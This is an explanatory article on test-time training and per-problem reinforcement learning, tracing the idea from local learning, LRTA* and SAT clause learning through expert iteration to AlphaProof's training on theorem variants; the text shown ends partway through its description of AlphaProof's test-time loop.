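# Test-time training and per-problem reinforcement learning in reasoning systems

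## What does it mean for a system to train on the problem it is solving?

In test-time training, a model continues to learn after its ordinary training has ended, using data made from the problem it has to solve. Developers normally train a model once, on a large body of data, and then leave it frozen, meaning that it stays the same however long it works on a question. Several recent reasoning systems instead train on the problem they are solving. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the theorem prover AlphaProof continued to train during the contest on self-generated variations of the contest problems. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model separately on each puzzle in ARC, a benchmark of small visual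 puzzles. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) did the same with open research problems, one at a time, using a method called TTT-Discover.

Per-problem learning, the wider category, is any change a system makes to itself, using data from one new problem, to solve that problem. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes this kind of learning, which happens during a task and is meant to help only with that task, from learning between tasks, which is meant to improve average performance later.

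### The parts of a system that looks for a proof

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) illustrates its prover with a theorem like this one: if P is true, and at least one of Q and R is true, then either P and Q are both true or P and R are both true. The prover works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It starts from a state, which lists what it may assume and what it still has to show, and reaches a new state by issuing a tactic, a short command. One tactic breaks the assumption into "P" and "Q or R". Another splits "Q or R" into two cases, leaving one state where Q is true and one where R is true. The prover must prove the theorem in both cases to finish.

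Search means trying tactics, looking at the resulting states, and going back when a line fails. A program could try everything for a theorem this small, but not for a competition problem, because a tactic can be almost any fragment of Lean code. The search therefore needs a heuristic to guide where it looks first. Provers like Aristotle learn two, a policy and a value function. The policy proposes what to try next, and here a good policy would propose the case split early. The value function estimates how good a state is. If the prover commits to proving "P and Q" before it has split the cases, it gets stuck because Q may be false. A good value function would give that state a low score, which would direct the search elsewhere.

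In Aristotle, one large neural network does both jobs. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights, and fine-tuning is further training of a working model on narrower data. Supervised learning requires an answer to copy, such as a tactic that an earlier proof used in the same state. Reinforcement learning works without such an answer by having the model make attempts, giving each one a reward, and making the better-rewarded attempts more likely.

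The reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks or scores an attempt. In Lean, a small logical kernel mechanically checks every step of a proof (Yao, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*). The reward for a prover is typically a yes or no on the completed proof. The objective, meaning what counts as success, is a proof of the stated theorem that the kernel accepts.

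Retraining billions of weights for every theorem would take a lot of computing power, so most current methods train small adapters instead. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains pairs of thin matrices added beside them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds nearly 17 million numbers, an adapter of rank 32 (the rank Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose) adds about 262,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Because the original weights don't change, removing the adapter is enough to undo what the system learned from one problem.

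### Three places where a change can happen

A system with a frozen model can still behave differently at the end of a long search than it did at the start. To see where the differences come from, it helps to write down what goes into a single attempt. In the notation of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, slightly rearranged:

a ∼ π(· | d, s, c; θ), with s and c drawn from H

Here *a* is the next attempt, π the policy, *d* the description of the problem, *s* an earlier partial solution to start from, *c* text carried over from earlier attempts, *H* the stored record of everything tried so far, and θ the weights. The description *d* stays fixed. The text given to the model, the record, and the weights can all change, but only a change to the weights is test-time training.

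Changing only the text in a model's context can achieve a lot. A model adds to its own context when it reasons at length before answering, or when it reads an error message and tries again. Yao put the frozen model GPT-5.4 in a loop with tools for searching Lean's mathematical library, and it solved 95.0% of 423 verified-programming tasks within 50 calls to the model.

Records are stored outside the model. In a proof search, they include the states already visited, the estimates attached to them and the lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem) already proved. They can also hold knowledge in ordinary language. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose weights never changed. Its findings were stored in a database and copied into the prompt on every turn. The agent completed its list of things to learn in about 32 actions, while comparable systems reportedly needed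 1,600 to 3,000. It solved no levels, although a simpler earlier version had solved two. Errors in reading the screen had entered the database as established facts, and the language model used to score the agent's progress gave high marks to a coherent but false account of the game. The 32 actions therefore measure how fast the agent filled its records and are weak evidence of how fast it learned the game.

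Aristotle makes changes in all three places. Its prompt includes the tactics that led to the current state. Its search keeps a graph of states, and after a failed attempt the system marks each lemma as proved or unproved and requests a revised list. If the main problem is still unsolved, the system retrains the model on traces of its own attempts and starts again. Before the 2025 Olympiad, the Harmonic Team found that this retraining let Aristotle solve hard problems that the original model had not solved with the same search budget. They single out proofs that use unfamiliar definitions with few ready-made results, where the model first has to work out how to chain basic commands together and retraining lets later attempts use what it learned.

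A stored lemma helps when the search retrieves it and the model uses it, whereas a weight update changes how the model responds to every later state, including states unlike anything stored. Whether this broader effect justifies the added training is an empirical question.

Some designs blur the line between training and using context. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) concerns models with "fast weights", a small memory that updates as the model reads while the main weights stay fixed. In one family of these models, part of the memory is the parameter vector of a small predictor that trains on the text as the model reads it. Researchers call this test-time training too, and Akyürek and colleagues describe that usage as related to theirs but distinct. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites formal results showing that one common version amounts to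 a form of learned linear attention. Since attention is the ordinary mechanism by which a language model draws on its context, this is a fair reason to count fast weights as an elaborate kind of context and to keep the term test-time training for changes to the weights that ordinary training produced. The boundary is partly a matter of convention, though.

### Four questions that sort the methods

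Test-time training methods differ in what they adapt to. A method can adapt to a single instance, such as a theorem, or to a task that comes with a few worked examples, such as an ARC puzzle. It can also adapt to a whole test set, carrying what it learned on one item over to the next, but this is per-problem learning only in a loose sense.

Methods also differ in the source of their training signal, which is probably the main factor in where a method can work at all. A new problem comes without its answer, so the system has to learn from something else. A verifier can judge attempts at the problem or at variants generated from it, such as special cases. Worked examples can serve as training data. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, retrieve similar texts from a large collection and train on those. A model can also write its own training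 material. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* describes a framework in which an agent picks out the inputs it is unsure about, generates one synthetic example for each, and makes a light, temporary update.

Test-time training from rewards is per-problem reinforcement learning, but in theorem proving the line between supervised learning and learning from reward isn't quite clean. The Harmonic Team train Aristotle's policy on proofs that its own search has found, in a loop known as expert iteration. Search finds better moves than the policy alone would, the policy learns to imitate them, and the improved policy guides the next search. Each update looks supervised, but the examples exist only because Lean accepted them, so it makes more sense to class the whole loop as learning from reward.

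Hardt and Sun restore the original weights after every test item, arguing that accumulating changes makes sense only if the next item resembles the current one. Other systems keep their updates. Resetting preserves the original generalist model and gives each problem a temporary specialist copy, adapted to that problem alone. When updates carry over from one problem to the next, the order in which problems arrive matters.

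| System | Unit of adaptation | Training signal | Kind of learning | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | One theorem | Lean's check of proofs of variants | Reward | Not stated in the 2024 announcement |
| ARC fine-tuning | One puzzle with its examples | The puzzle's own examples | Supervised | Temporary adapter for each puzzle |
| TTT-Discover | One research problem | A numerical score for each attempt | Reward | The solution is the product; the adapted model is only a means |

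### Local learning and its descendants

Hardt and Sun trace the idea of fitting a new model for each question to the late 1970s, when statisticians used locally weighted regression to fit a separate line around each point that needed a prediction, giving nearby data more weight. Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik applied the idea to neural networks in 1992 and called it local learning. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits in the usual way. For each new digit, they found the most similar training images and retrained only the network's last layer on them, because retraining the whole network each time would have been too slow. Accounts differ on how they measured similarity. Hardt and Sun describe it as distance between pixels. *Memory-Based Methods for Regression and Classification*, a summary by Dietterich, Wettschereck and colleagues of a workshop where Bottou spoke, describes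 it as distance between activations in the network's final hidden layer.

In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that the method reached an error rate of 3.3% on a standard set of digits, better than any previous system, but was "quite slow". Three months later his colleague Patrice Simard reached 2.5% with a better similarity measure that allows for small rotations and shifts of a character. Dietterich and colleagues report that Bottou concluded from such comparisons that the better the general knowledge a system brings to a query, the less it has to learn on the spot. With Simard's near-perfect measure, a classifier needed only the single nearest example. With the network's hidden layer as the measure, it needed about 200 local examples, and with raw features it needed the whole training set.

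Vapnik called this style of inference transduction. His principle for it, quoted by Hardt and Sun, was to try to get "the answer that you really need but not a more general ..."

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2020) introduced the name test-time training and the modern form of the method. The paper addresses distribution shift, where image classifiers do much worse because test images differ from training images, for instance through blur or noise. To learn from a single unlabeled test image, the program rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. Since the program chooses the rotation, the correct label for this task is already known.

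The network is Y-shaped, with shared lower layers (weights θₑ) feeding one branch that classifies the object and another that predicts the rotation. Ordinary training fits all the weights to both tasks together. At test time, the system makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of a new image *x* and takes ten training steps on the shared layers to reduce the rotation error on those copies. It then classifies the object using the updated shared layers and the unchanged object branch, and discards the update. The classifier's weights therefore depend on the image, as θ(x), instead of being a single fixed θ. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the result, so it adapts to the whole stream.

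On small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, the single-image version always beat a network that had the same two-task training but frozen weights. The online version often cut the error by more than ten percentage points and never raised it by more than 0.2 points. On 13 of the 15 corruptions, it also beat a method that had all the unlabelled test images in advance. Sun and colleagues attribute this last result to the fact that their method could forget the old images, whereas the other method needed features that suited both old and new ones.

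The free label does not always help. In a test on video frames, accuracy rose from 15.5% with the frozen network to 21.6% on dogs, and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but stayed at 70.2% on aeroplanes. Rotation is less informative for aeroplanes, presumably because they can appear at almost any angle in flight. Sun and colleagues show, for a simplified (convex) case, that training on the substitute task helps when, roughly, the steps that reduce its error also tend to reduce error on the real task. Anything a system learns from in place of the missing answer has to meet a similar condition.

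Hardt and Sun applied the approach to language models. For each test passage, they retrieved 50 similar texts and took one training step on each, or a few if the text was long. This lowered a standard measure of prediction error by about 20%. The reduction exceeded 60% on computer code for models that had seen little code in training. A model that had already trained on the full collection gained less, which fits the trade-off Bottou described thirty years earlier.

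Dietterich and colleagues ended their workshop summary with questions the participants could not answer. One was whether methods that delay learning until a query arrives must do extra computation that methods that learn everything beforehand can avoid. A theorem prover that delays learning spends time specializing a general model for one theorem, and may have to do so again for the next. This bears on the orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, when people take the thesis to imply that one general search procedure could serve all those goals efficiently. If a system must rebuild its heuristics for each problem, it is unclear in what sense it is one general searcher that could be given any goal.

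## Did earlier search programs already learn while they searched?

Programs have revised their own heuristics in the middle of a search since at least 1990, when Richard Korf published learning real-time A*, or LRTA*. The older algorithm A* plans a complete path to the goal before taking the first step. LRTA* looks only a short way ahead, takes a step, and corrects its estimate of the remaining distance. *Learning in Real-Time Search* (Bulitko and Lee, 2011) gives the example of a robot that drives to work every morning in a town it doesn't know. Its first route may be bad, but each trip corrects some of its estimates, and it eventually settles on a nearly optimal route. Because LRTA* looks only a short way ahead, it can also start moving sooner. In the time A* needs to set one character walking across a game map, LRTA* can do the same for several orders of magnitude more.

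### A heuristic that fits one goal

LRTA* keeps a table *h* with an estimated distance to the goal for each state. In the simplest case every move costs 1 and the program looks one move ahead. Before leaving a state *s*, it applies this update:

h(s) ← max( h(s), min over neighbours s′ of [1 + h(s′)] )

It then moves to the neighbour with the smallest 1 + h(s′). Any path from *s* has to go through one of its neighbours, so the distance to the goal is at least one step plus the smallest distance from any of those neighbours. The max keeps the old value whenever it is larger.

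For example, an agent might search a corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4, with the goal at 4 and a table that starts with all zeros. The agent starts at 0, where the update raises h(0) to 1, and moves to state 1. There it compares going back (1 + 1 = 2) with going on (1 + 0 = 1), and goes on. When it reaches the goal, it returns to 0 for another trial and keeps the updated table.

| | h(0) | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) | h(4) |
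|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After trial 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After trial 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After trial 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After trial 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Correct distances spread back from the goal, one state per trial. After four trials the table is exactly right, and a fifth changes nothing.

If the goal moves to state 0 but the table is kept, an agent that starts at state 1, right beside the new goal, compares 1 + 4 for state 0 with 1 + 2 for state 2. It walks to state 2 and on to state 4, the farthest state from the goal. Setting h(0) to zero by hand only partly fixes this. The smallest neighbouring sum at state 1 is now 1, but the update takes the larger of 3 and 1, so h(1) stays at 3 permanently. If the agent then makes repeated trials from state 4, breaking ties towards the goal, the table settles at 0, 3, 4, 5,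 6. The agent can find its way again only because it has raised the values of states 2 to 4 above the stale h(1), and every estimate except the goal's is now too high by two. In a building with several corridors, an inflated estimate like this could make the agent miss the shorter route.

The max prevents the agent from ever lowering a value, which Bulitko and Lee explain speeds up learning if the initial heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates a distance. A table of zeros is admissible for every goal, but the table that the agent learned in the corridor is admissible for a goal at 4 and wrong for a goal at 0, because the learning that made it useful was specific to one goal.

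Other versions of the algorithm can recover from this. *Search-Space Characterization for Real-time Heuristic Search* (2013) gives a version of LRTA* without the max, in which h(1) would drop to 1 on the agent's next visit. In *Moving Target Search*, Ishida and Korf (1991) studied goals that move during the search and proved that their program always catches a target whose average speed is lower than its own. Shimbo and Ishida (1999) argue in the Japanese article *Completeness of Moving-Target Search* that the method's rule against lowering estimates can safely be removed. A program could also store a separate estimate for every pair of state and goal, which for the corridor means 25 numbers instead of 5. It would keep what it had learned about the old goal but would still have to learn about the new one.

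Relearning is also slow. According to *Search-Space Characterization for Real-time Heuristic Search*, LRTA* tends to "scrub" back and forth over a small area while it corrects estimates that are too low, which has been a major barrier to its use in commercial games. LRTA* counts as per-problem learning, but each correction changes the estimate for one state and doesn't improve the estimates for similar states elsewhere.

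### Learning from dead ends

Programs that solve logic puzzles called SAT problems learn something more general from their mistakes. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. The solver has to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause, or show that no such values exist. It picks a variable, gives it a value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction.

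Suppose the solver has set D, A and B to true, in that order. One clause then forces C to be true and another forces C to be false. A simple solver would back up and try something else. A clause-learning solver traces the conflict to A and B alone and adds a new clause that prevents both from being true. From then on, setting A to true immediately makes B false, whatever the value of D. One learned clause can block very many similar dead ends.

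The solver also needs a heuristic for which variable to set next, and it can learn this during the run as well. Liang, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Learning Rate Based Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers* (2016), treat the choice as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to work out which to play. Here each variable is a machine, and its payout *r* is the share of recently learned clauses that it helped to produce. If the solver learns five clauses while a variable has a value, and the variable contributed to two of them, the payout is 2/5. The solver keeps a running estimate for each variable *v*:

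Q(v) ← (1 − α) · Q(v) + α · r

The step size α shrinks from 0.4 to 0.06 during the run, and the solver always picks the free variable with the highest estimate. All estimates start at zero for each new formula, so the solver learns its heuristic from scratch.

Liang and colleagues ran this rule, with two refinements, on 1,975 competition problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. It solved 1,279, while the same solver with VSIDS, the dominant rule since 2001, solved 1,179. This is a big difference, since two leading developers they quote say that solving ten more problems usually points to an important new feature. But VSIDS also adapts during the run, by raising the scores of variables involved in recent conflicts, so the experiment compares two ways of learning and doesn't measure the benefit of learning itself. Most of the gain came from hard combinatorial problems. On the 2014 set of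 application problems, VSIDS was slightly ahead, solving 199 to the new rule's 193. But *A New Rewarding Mechanism for Branching Heuristic in SAT Solvers* reports that a solver built on the new rule won the gold medal in the main application track of the 2016 SAT Competition.

It is less clear why the rule works. Without its refinements, the new rule solved 1,212 problems, more than VSIDS, even though VSIDS ranked higher on average on the quantity the new rule tries to maximise. Producing many learned clauses is probably only part of what makes a variable a good choice.

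### Practising on easier problems

A clause learned from one formula is usually no use for another. A program can learn something that applies to states it has never visited by training a model to predict a state's distance to the goal from its features. This training requires solved examples, which hard problems don't come with. In *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions* (2010), Jabbari Arfaee, Zilles and Holte get these examples by starting with the problems that a weak heuristic can already solve.

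Their program attempts a set of practice puzzles, with a time limit of one second each at first. Every state on the path of a solved puzzle becomes a training example, labelled with the number of moves left to the goal. A small neural network learns to predict that number, and the program uses the prediction as an improved heuristic when it returns to the unsolved puzzles. If it solves too few new ones, it doubles the time limit. If all the practice puzzles are too hard at the start, it makes easier ones by taking random moves backwards from the goal, a few at first and then more.

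In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. After 11 minutes of this training with 500 practice puzzles, the search had to examine about 4,000 times fewer positions. Its solutions were on average 4.5% longer than the shortest possible, because the learned heuristic sometimes overestimates the number of moves left. For the five-by-five version, training took 18 days with 5,000 practice puzzles, and the program then solved a new puzzle in about ten seconds.

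Taking eighteen days makes sense only for someone with many puzzles to solve. Jabbari Arfaee's master's thesis of the same title (2010) therefore adapts the method to a single puzzle, and the journal paper *Learning heuristic functions for large state spaces* (Jabbari Arfaee, Zilles and Holte, 2011) presents both versions. The single-puzzle version alternates between learning better heuristics and trying to solve the puzzle with those it has. Under the better of two schedules, the newest heuristic gets half of the solving time, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Older attempts continue because one of them may be close to finishing. With five seconds of learning for every second of solving, the program solved five-by-five puzzles in about 16 minutes on average, including training. Its solutions were 6.9% longer than optimal. Two existing methods that guaranteed a shortest solution took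 about 10 hours and about two days.

More learning wasn't always better. On Rubik's Cube, the program learned the first two heuristics quickly, but the next took more than six hours. The average time for one cube ranged from about 15 to 27 hours depending on the schedule, and the schedules with the most learning were the slowest. The split between learning and solving was set by hand, and the thesis leaves open how to find the best one.

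It is debatable whether this is per-problem learning. The practice puzzles start from the goal and don't depend on the puzzle the user wants solved, so the same heuristics would work for another puzzle with the same goal. SACH, a system that Humphrey, Bramanti-Gregor and Davis described in 1995, is a clearer case. According to a summary by Jabbari Arfaee and colleagues, SACH learned a heuristic for a single problem from its successive failures to solve that problem.

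### Expert iteration

Bootstrapping learns only from problems that the search has solved. In a board game, expert iteration, the loop that Aristotle uses for proofs, can learn from any position. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method. They call the network the apprentice and the search the expert, and the loop has four steps:

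1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. The expert searches each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to reproduce those proportions.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, and the loop starts again.

The expert is a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations from a position and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. In each simulated position *s*, it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

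r(s,a) / n(s,a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s,a) ) + w · π(a|s) / ( n(s,a) + 1 )

Here n(s) is the number of visits to the position, n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and r(s,a) is the sum of the results. The first term is the move's average result so far, and the second is a bonus for rarely tried moves. The last term adds the apprentice's policy π and shrinks as the search collects its own results, so those results can outweigh a bad guess. The constants *c* and *w* set the strength of the second and last terms.

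Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. On a nine-by-nine board, an apprentice network trained only to imitate an unguided search played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games. When the apprentice guided the search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate to only 56%. The learned heuristic therefore improved play far more than using the same computing time for extra search.

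The apprentice also played better when it was trained on the expert's full proportions rather than only on its single best move. Both kinds of training predicted the best move about equally well, with error rates of 47.7% for the proportions and 47.0% for the single move. But training on the proportions produced a player about 50 Elo points stronger, a lead that means winning roughly 57% of games. The proportions show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can put less weight on choices that hardly matter.

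The program started with only the rules of Hex. After the full loop, it played MoHex 1.0, from the program family that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. It won 75.3% of games with 10,000 simulations per move on each side, and 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000. MoHex 1.0 was the newest version available for the comparison, but version 2.0 was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board.

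DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned Go with roughly 100,000 times as much training computation. Its successor AlphaZero extended the loop to chess and shogi and reached superhuman strength in all three games. AlphaZero plays itself using tree search. After each game, it stores every position with the proportion of the search spent on each move and the game's final result. The network trains on these records, improving its policy by learning to predict the proportions and its value function by learning to predict the results.

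All of this training happens before the match. During a game, AlphaZero's weights stay fixed, although the statistics in its search tree change with every simulation, which some researchers argue is already a kind of learning. In test-time training, a system runs its training loop on the problem it is trying to solve, as AlphaProof does with variants of one theorem.

### Weight updates in place of a tree

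In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) updated the network's weights during the game itself to avoid a weakness of search trees. A tree stores separate statistics for each position, which are informative only if the search visits the same positions many times. That rarely happens in problems with a huge number of possible moves or with random events. A network, by contrast, can apply what it learned from one position to similar ones.

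At the start of each game, the program makes a copy of its trained policy network. During the game it simulates continuations with the copy. When a simulation of *t* further moves ends in a position s_L, the original value function V scores the position between −1 and 1, and the program changes the copy's weights θ:

θ ← θ + α · V(s_L) · Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), summed over the simulated moves i = 1 to t

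The gradient ∇ log π gives the direction to change the weights to make a move more likely. Each simulation therefore makes all its moves more likely if it ends well and less likely if it ends badly. Anthony and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning the general policy to the current part of the game. The method is an early example of per-problem reinforcement learning with a neural network. Earlier methods used simpler models. David Silver's Temporal Difference Search used linear value functions, and in 2015 Graf and Platzner updated a linear policy during games of Go.

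The program updates only the policy head, the last part of the network, which adds negligible computation. Updating the whole network would have made each simulation require three to four times as much computation. It also led to weaker play, even without counting the extra computation, perhaps because a few hundred simulations provide too little data for so many weights.

As a control, the experiments set the learning rate α to zero, which turns Policy Gradient Search into an ordinary Monte Carlo search with a frozen policy. Learning during play added about 65 Elo points on average across six networks of different strengths, each with 800 simulations per move, but tree search was still about 20 points better. However, Hex suits tree search because its positions recur often, and Anthony and colleagues left the problems that had motivated Policy Gradient Search to future work. They also tuned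 the learning rate separately for each network. When they later used a rate that suited a different network, most of the advantage over frozen search disappeared.

They then used Policy Gradient Search as the expert in expert iteration. The resulting player beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, using 800 simulations per move against MoHex's 10,000. A player trained in the same way with frozen search as its expert lost to MoHex by 540 to 108. Small differences between the experts had compounded during training, since each apprentice guides the search that trains the next one. The player trained with tree search as its expert was the strongest of the three.

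In 2021 Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues applied fine-tuning during play to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Hidden cards multiply the situations that a search has to consider, and tabular search, which stores separate statistics in a table, tends to work poorly when there are so many. The researchers instead trained the policy network with reinforcement learning during the game, and set a new record for programs playing Hanabi with copies of themselves. Their method also beat tabular search in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

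Training on one problem had meanwhile appeared in route planning. In 2016 Irwan Bello and colleagues trained a network to propose short tours through a set of cities, using the length of each tour as a penalty. Their method, Active Search, continues this training on a single map. It samples tours, makes the shorter ones more likely, and keeps the shortest. On maps of 100 cities, Active Search starting from a trained network found slightly shorter tours than sampling from the same network without further training. It can also start from an untrained network, because computing the length of a tour doesn't require knowing the shortest one.

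Updating every weight for every map was slow and took a lot of memory. Efficient Active Search, first released in 2021 by André Hottung and colleagues, changes only a small set of values for each map, such as the weights of an added layer. Its versions clearly outperformed sampling from the same frozen models. On delivery problems with vehicles of limited capacity, they also beat LKH3, a well-known solver built on hand-designed heuristics, and they helped models handle maps much larger than those they were trained on. Training this way is harder on a difficult theorem, because a failed proof usually earns no reward, while even a poor tour has a length that the system can learn from.

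## How does AlphaProof train itself on one theorem?

AlphaProof makes up for the missing reward by training on easier variants of the theorem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of these variants, and AlphaProof trains on the ones it proves or disproves, retrying the original theorem as it improves. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) described the method in *Nature* more than a year after Google DeepMind announced the first results. Most of the method's components come from AlphaProof's ordinary training.

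### Proof as a game for one player

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. The position is the current Lean state and a move is a tactic, both written as text. The game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a shorter proof scores higher.

When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the score counts only the longest branch. If one tactic leaves two subgoals that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the score is −8, which is one for the split and seven for the longer branch. If a different tactic leaves two subgoals that need 5 each, the score is −6. Counting every tactic would give −11 in both cases. Hubert and colleagues chose to count only the longest branch because this encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

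A network with 3 billion parameters supplies both the policy and the value function, which here estimates how many tactics the longest branch still needs. A tree search uses both. At each state *s*, it follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √( Σ_b N(s,b) ) / ( N(s,a) + 1 )

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the search has followed tactic *a* from state *s*, and the sum runs over all tactics *b* available in that state. The factor c(s) sets how strongly the search favours tactics it has rarely tried. Q converts the estimated number of remaining steps into a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 when one step remains, 0.91 when ten remain and 0.37 when a hundred remain.

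The temperature τ flattens the differences between the policy's tactic probabilities, and Hubert and colleagues set it to 200, which almost removes them. A tactic with a probability of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.997, and one with a probability of 0.001 still gets 0.966. The policy therefore guides the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree. The search samples six tactics at a time from the policy, and samples more at states it visits repeatedly.

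When a goal splits into subgoals, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q to pick the subgoal that looks hardest, because work on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one is false. AlphaProof can also try to disprove a statement by proving its negation. It keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt because a prover can return to any earlier state, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move and wait for its opponent.

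### Eighty million practice theorems

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs a large supply of theorems to attempt. A chess program can generate all the positions it needs by playing from the opening position, but mathematics has no equivalent starting point for generating theorems.

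Far more problems exist in ordinary language than in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them. It turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many different translations of each problem. Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the final translator's single best attempt was correct 60% of the time. AlphaProof can still train on a mistranslated problem, because it is a precise statement to try to prove or disprove.

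A program called the matchmaker chooses which statements AlphaProof practises on. It gives a weight of 1 to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. Statements that AlphaProof consistently fails to solve get 0.1, and those it reliably proves get 0.001. Once AlphaProof has disproved a statement, the matchmaker drops it. Most of the practice is therefore on statements near the limit of what the current network can do. The network then trains on the proofs and disproofs the search finds, which is expert iteration again.

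This main run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the translations took about 100,000 more. The training made search much more efficient. With only 300 simulations, each of which adds one state to the search tree, the final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search.

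Earlier provers had also used reinforcement learning. Hubert and colleagues cite work such as TacticZero, which Minchao Wu and three colleagues presented in 2021. It learned to prove theorems without human proofs to imitate. AlphaProof adds much greater scale and a further round of reinforcement learning for an individual theorem.

### Why the theorem alone is not enough

AlphaProof's network never trains on failed attempts, although they do change the matchmaker's records. If AlphaProof trained only on one hard theorem, every attempt would fail, so the network would have no examples to learn from and its weights would never change. The reward of −1 per tactic wouldn't help, because it can be used only to compare finished proofs, not to tell which failed attempt came closer.

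Problem 2 from the 2024 Olympiad shows how variants can help. The task is to find all pairs of positive integers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough *n*. The only such pair is a = b = 1. The table lists variants of this theorem, made up for illustration.

| Change | New statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Special case | The same theorem, assuming a = b | True and easy: both numbers are aⁿ + a, which keeps growing unless a = 1 |
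| Weaker conclusion | At least one of a and b is 1 | True, and about half of the original |
| Lemma | ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a for infinitely many n | True, and the main step of a short proof |
| Weaker assumption | The same theorem, but a and b may be zero | False: a = 0 and b = 1 always give a divisor of 1 |

The lemma is the most valuable of these. If ab + 1 divides both numbers for infinitely many *n*, it must divide the constant that their greatest common divisor eventually equals, and therefore aⁿ + b for every large *n*. But aⁿ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by ab + 1 for infinitely many *n*, so ab + 1 must also divide b + 1, which is only possible if a = 1. The same argument gives b = 1. A prover that has practised the lemma has already used the remainder arithmetic it needs for the rest of the proof.

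DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave simpler examples of actual variants in a podcast interview. According to Rute's (2024) summary of the interview for the Lean community, AlphaProof might first try a statement for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound.

AlphaProof uses both Gemini and an ordinary program to generate variants of the theorem. Gemini's prompts include examples drawn from 791 pairs of a Lean problem and a variant of it. The examples demonstrate classic problem-solving strategies, many from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as simplifying, generalising, proposing a lemma, or looking for an analogy. Depending on the prompt, Gemini generates either one variant or a connected set, such as a breakdown of the problem into parts or the hypothetical steps of a proof. The program systematically alters the theorem's assumptions and goals, so that small changes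 don't depend on Gemini generating them.

Lean then checks that each variant is a well-formed statement. Promising variants become starting points for more variants, in up to 15 rounds. One sign of promise is text that closely resembles the target's. This test is crude because a tiny change can make a theorem false, as the last row of the table shows. After removing duplicates, the system has hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

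The variants are not guaranteed to be true or useful. AlphaProof can still learn from a false variant, because a disproof counts as a success. The matchmaker soon gives a low weight to variants that are trivial or hopeless. Hubert and colleagues report that how well the method works depends on both the number and the quality of the variants.

### Turning the generalist into a specialist

AlphaProof's test-time RL starts from a copy of the network that came out of the main run. It then repeats the main training loop with a different set of problems:

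1. The matchmaker picks the target or one of its variants and asks for a proof or a disproof.
2. The current network guides a search. The budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles with each recent failure on that problem, up to a limit of 16,000.
3. Lean checks the result. Successful attempts go into a store of training examples.
4. The network trains on the stored examples, and the updated network guides the next searches.
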